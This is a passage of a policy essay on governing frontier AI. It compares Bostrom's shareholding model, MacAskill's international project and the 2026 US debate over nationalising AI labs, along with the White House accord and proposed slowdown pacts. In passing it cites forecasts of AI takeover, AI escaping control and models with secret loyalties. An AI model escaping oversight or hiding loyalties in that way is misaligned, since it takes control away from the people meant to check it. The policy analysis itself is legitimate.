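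The comparison is more convincing for money than for control, because Bostrom suggests several classes of share. In his illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share has 1,000. If a company issued 990,000 ordinary shares and 10,000 founders' shares, the founders would receive 1 per cent of the profits and hold 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but the founders of current AI companies might refuse to sell shares unless they kept control.

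This is quite different from the singleton Bostrom once described, because the company and its host government could each obstruct the other. Foreign governments could also buy shares, regulate the products sold in their countries and perhaps hold some of the keys. In 2019 Bostrom considered how a superpower might impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. In 2025 he listed a lower chance of extreme concentrations of power among his model's advantages.

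But he has not clearly given up the idea of a singleton. His model is for the period before full superintelligence, and he leaves how to govern afterwards to people who will know more and may have superintelligent advisers. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. With one company, the US government could suppress domestic competitors and use its influence over chip supplies to hold back foreign rivals. If the company and the government acted together, they might come close to the agency he described in 2005.

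Forethought's note on world government gives the strongest reason to doubt the plan. Company boards were not designed to govern political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or simply ignore them, and even an obedient one would be serving a small fraction of society. Bostrom could reply that a national project might obey only the president. He also accepts that regulation would be too slow if AI advanced in a sudden leap, so the government might need to put its own people inside the company. That would make the company and the government less able to restrain each other.

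### Building, using and deciding

The designs give different answers to the questions of who builds the most advanced AI, who may use it and who decides.

| Design | Who builds | Who may use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive accelerationism | Many developers | Many people, with the most help for defenders | Mostly individuals and local communities; international bodies could order a pause |
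| Plural AI | Several companies, and anyone who adapts an open model | Nearly everyone | Each developer and user |
| International project | One project for the most dangerous kinds; companies for the rest | Members, and countries in good standing, for the models it releases | The United States on ordinary matters; six of nine founders must agree to major ones |
| Open Global Investment, one company | One company | Customers whom the company and its host government allow | Voting shareholders and the host government |
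| Open Global Investment, several companies | Several companies | The same, with more sellers to choose from | Each company's voting shareholders and the host government |

Several of these designs concentrate one kind of power while spreading another. MacAskill's project would put the most dangerous work in one place and send the profits to countries that had no part in running it. A few people could control Bostrom's company even if it had millions of owners. Truthout makes a similar complaint about the open-weights letter and another letter from AI employees who want to slow the most advanced work. It argues that together they would spread AI throughout the economy while a few companies kept the most powerful systems and helped write the rules. People who download a model can change their own copy, but they have no say in what its maker builds next.

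Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, including a partnership between allied governments and companies. The partnership would run a pilot project, gradually increase its investment, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. This design would move from many developers to one, so before the last independent project was absorbed, the partners would have to settle who would make decisions.

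MacAskill's narrower monopoly is the fullest attempt to combine the two families. It would leave most AI open to competition and share control over the part that might escape everyone's control. This depends on distinguishing AI that can automate AI research from AI that cannot. One reader of his note thought the line would be difficult to draw and asked whether he had seen a workable definition. An AI that writes software well enough to sell to banks can also write software for an AI lab, so the project might have to either monopolise one of the industry's most valuable products or leave open the route to superintelligence that it was set up to close.

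## The dispute over nationalising AI companies in 2026

MacAskill's project and Bostrom's shareholding model both keep private companies in business. In 2026 American politicians, executives and journalists argued about whether the state should own the AI companies, a simpler and more drastic idea. They talked mostly about jobs, profits, lawsuits and billionaires, and much less about the far future.

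Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes nationalisation, distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, from "soft" forms, such as taking some of its shares or profits. Both differ from a national AGI project. A government could own half of each of five AI companies and leave them competing, or merge five labs under defence contracts, as Aschenbrenner expected, without owning any shares.

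### From a threat to a share of the profits

The dispute began when Amodei said he could not in good conscience agree to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Fortune (2026) reported in March that the government had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk to the military, and had then signed a deal with OpenAI for classified work. According to Gizmodo (2026), Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and businesses, told a technology conference that AI companies should expect nationalisation if they took people's white-collar jobs and also let down the military.

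The dispute also gives a reason not to nationalise. Anthropic was free to say no, although the government could find another supplier. If the state had owned the company, it could have replaced Amodei.

In early June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the *New York Times* that the government should own half of each big AI company. Under his bill, as described in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), the companies would pay a one-off 50 per cent tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote with them, take seats on the boards and pay dividends to citizens. Within days President Trump said he found the idea of a "partnership with the American public" very interesting. Dolan noted in the Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* that officials had reportedly already talked to companies, including OpenAI, about giving up shares voluntarily.

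Thierer answered both men on 8 June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way of finding out which ideas work, because many firms try different things and most fail. He argues that officials who part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech, and thinks broad taxes and general regulations could deal with the real problems. His argument is strong against Sanders's board seats but weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would let the government profit from the companies without running them, though officials might still favour a firm the state part-owned.

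In July press reports said that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a stake of about that size, 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), called this a payment to stop Trump from attacking the company. He asked how the money would reach the public, and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Trump had promised that the public would become "very rich". Divided among some 340 million Americans, OpenAI's 5 per cent comes to a single payment of about $125 each, and half the company would come to about $1,250. The sums could grow. The government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel had quintupled in value by June, but that gain is weak evidence of how a stake in OpenAI would perform.

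Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that nationalisation usually starts with shares, subsidies, companies' dependence on government orders, and national security vetoes, rather than with a seizure. On his definition, it had already begun in several countries. The definition is so broad that most defence contractors would meet it, but it captures how a government might gain control of an AI company in small steps, none of which looks like a takeover. Kalash favours small public stakes with limited voting rights, held in a fund that politicians cannot direct. He warns that a government that is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once may protect it from competition and safety rules.

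### What Michael and Karp said in September

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development and a larger role for the state. Four days later a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies. "I hope not," he said. BOL News reports that he didn't want the government to help run the companies, even though it had taken a tenth of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. He also opposed regulating AI before release, preferring to enforce existing laws when a product proved unsafe, but he warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives.

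Karp appeared on the same programme the next day, and reports of what he wanted differ. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* quotes him as saying that the AI businesses "have to be nationalized" or else all his clients will sue, which reads like a recommendation. But the longer quotation in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* begins "The view that I believe they have is", so Karp was describing what he thought the AI companies wanted. When the interviewer pressed him on whether the government should take them over, he said he didn't know what it would do, and that a company that offered the state half its shares would see its value collapse. In June he had predicted on CNBC that the left would soon find Sanders's 50 per cent too timid, as Gizmodo reported. On this evidence, Karp expected nationalisation and suspected that the companies wanted it, but did not campaign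 for it.

Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) likewise took Karp to be calling the companies' bluff, and noted that neither Amodei nor Altman had used the word "nationalisation". Karp has a commercial interest here, since Palantir's software can run on open models. He argued in the same interview that businesses should avoid giving their data to closed ones.

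His point about liability is still serious. He thinks developers should first of all be liable for what they build, and Michael's preference for enforcing existing law relies on much the same idea. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits will deter them far too little. Nationalisation doesn't solve this, because it shifts the costs to taxpayers without reducing the risk.

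### Ackerman's call to nationalise

The journalist Spencer Ackerman did want nationalisation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, Ackerman (2026) argued that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. He cited an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who in September had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman thought it nihilistic to go on building the technology while believing that. Others suspect that such forecasts are a way to raise share prices. Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts are sincere, and Ackerman thought either possibility was a reason not to trust the owners.

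Ackerman also attacked a bill that Anthropic had drafted, under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. He described this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for stopping a release in advance does not excuse smaller harms afterwards. His objection that a company should not draft the limits on its own conduct is stronger.

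His evidence supports outside inspection more directly than it supports public ownership. It gives people reason to distrust the present owners, but a government that took over would employ many of the same researchers and could keep their work secret for national security reasons.

### What the government has actually done

As of November 2026, the United States has no publicly known national AGI project. The government has not merged the leading labs, and its measures so far treat them as separate businesses.

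| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First official meeting on the Genesis Mission | Brings in 24 technology companies as science agencies adopt AI |
| June 2026 | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to models before release |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits |
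| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and reports within 120 days |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force | Coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI |

The Genesis Mission comes closest to a national project in name, but *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes it as an order for agencies to use AI, with companies as advisers. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the June order is voluntary and asks for 30 days' access, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

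The accord is one page long. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the ceremony without signing, as did Karp, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company promises four things:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
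2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them as well.
4. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults.

Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no agreed method of testing. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which is close to the opposite of nationalisation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing, though the signatories left open the possibility of making the measures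 law later.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not do AI research. Its report on the federal government's role in AI is due around the start of February 2027, if the 120-day deadline began with the announcement. The group could recommend a national project, though one member has already spoken against even partial government ownership.

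The Justice Department's task force is an enforcement body. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its purposes include protecting American AI from foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation". A secret AGI project might also exist, but Katzke and Futerman's doubts about keeping one hidden still apply.

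### Slowing down while the companies stay separate

In his essay, Amodei proposes an alternative to government ownership, in which outside evaluators work inside the labs, the leading companies coordinate how fast they advance, and governments cooperate globally. Evaluators inside a lab can see a dangerous ability while the company is still training the model, whereas the June order gives officials at most a month before release. Coordination is meant to let companies slow down together, since one that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

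Christiano made a more urgent case in his Hinton Lectures in November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk even within six to twelve months, though he regards any exact figure as a subjective opinion. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, because the world still lacks the security, institutions and risk management needed to stop quickly in an emergency. His proposed remedies range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He spoke for himself, but he also sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

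Sanders took a third approach in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The ban fits badly with his other bill. If a public fund held half of a company worth $850 billion, and a ban halved the company's value, the fund would lose over $200 billion. Citizens expecting dividends might therefore oppose the ban.

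### Would a pact between companies concentrate power?

In November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of AI and called on the industry to change course. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he argued that executives avoid this option because it "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

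On this view, coordination among a few companies is a concentration of power. Unelected executives would decide how quickly a technology that affects everyone arrives, and they might set rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Michael similarly suspects that some people are spreading fear to obtain decisions that favour established firms. Davidson and Hadshar had relied on rival labs to expose each other's secret loyalties, and companies that meet regularly to agree on their pace may become less willing to do so. The accord already provides for such meetings to set common standards.

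The other answer is that a pact to slow down gives nobody a new ability. Its members keep their own staff, models and boards, and any member can leave. If evaluators inside each lab can speak freely, outsiders learn more about the companies' work than they do now. A pact might also prevent the outcome that longtermists fear most, in which one lab pulls so far ahead that nobody can check it.

Whether it would do so depends on the terms. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of the next one. If the companies agree on a ceiling that nobody may pass for a year, the second lab reaches the ceiling and the lead disappears. If they agree to work at half speed, the second lab needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the lead lasts twice as long. An agreement that covers only public releases could be worse than none, because each company could keep using much stronger models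 privately while its customers waited.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which Ferguson's commission helps to enforce, so they would probably need the government's permission. A pact could therefore give the president's officials a good deal of influence over the companies, even if the government owned no shares. A public agreement that limits what labs do internally, with inspectors the companies do not choose, would leave power more widely spread than an unrestrained race would, but a private understanding between chief executives probably would not.

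### The arguments by their ground

The table marks which arguments come from longtermists, meaning writers in and around that community, and which come from others. Aschenbrenner is hard to place because he once worked for the FTX Future Fund, which paid for longtermist projects, but he argues in his essays mostly from national security.

| Ground | For government control | Against |
|---|---|---|
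| Safety | Private owners keep building what their own staff fear (others). A merged project could afford to stop (Aschenbrenner) | A national project would race too, and rivals might attack it (longtermists). Courts can punish harm under existing law (others) |
| Democratic accountability | A few very rich owners now make decisions that belong to the public (others) | A president with obedient AI could rule without anyone's consent (longtermists). The state would be owner, customer and regulator at once (others) |
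| Wealth | The public paid for much of the underlying science and should share the profits (others) | Taxes could share the profits without public ownership (others). Most of the world would get nothing (longtermists) |
| Rivalry with China | Only the state can keep out Chinese spies (Aschenbrenner) | Competing firms innovate faster (others). A national project could provoke China to race (longtermists) |

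The safety case for nationalisation assumes that the government would be more careful than the companies. Trump has called some warnings about AI a hoax and has rejected a general slowdown. If he had taken over the labs in the autumn of 2026, control would have passed from executives, some of whom were asking to slow down, to a president who refused. A later president might reverse that policy, but that president's successor would also inherit control of the labs.

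Ackerman and Forethought's researchers both fear that a few people will use AI without any check on them. Ackerman thinks mainly of billionaires, so he turns to the state. Forethought's researchers also worry about heads of government, who are involved in more than half of the risk in nonplus's forecast. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams also quotes, shares Ackerman's fear but denies that superintelligence is coming, and locates the danger in the people who control the software. The effect of Sanders's fund would depend largely on who appointed its directors. If the president chose them all, he would gain half the votes in every large AI company.

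The argument from wealth gives the least support to public control, because a fund can collect dividends without voting. But non-voting shares would not address Ackerman's complaint, because the same people would still run the labs.

Clayton appealed to rivalry, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a reason to go faster, but going faster does not require the government to own anything. Congress could pay several companies to compete, much as the U.S.-China Commission recommended in 2024, and buy what they produce.
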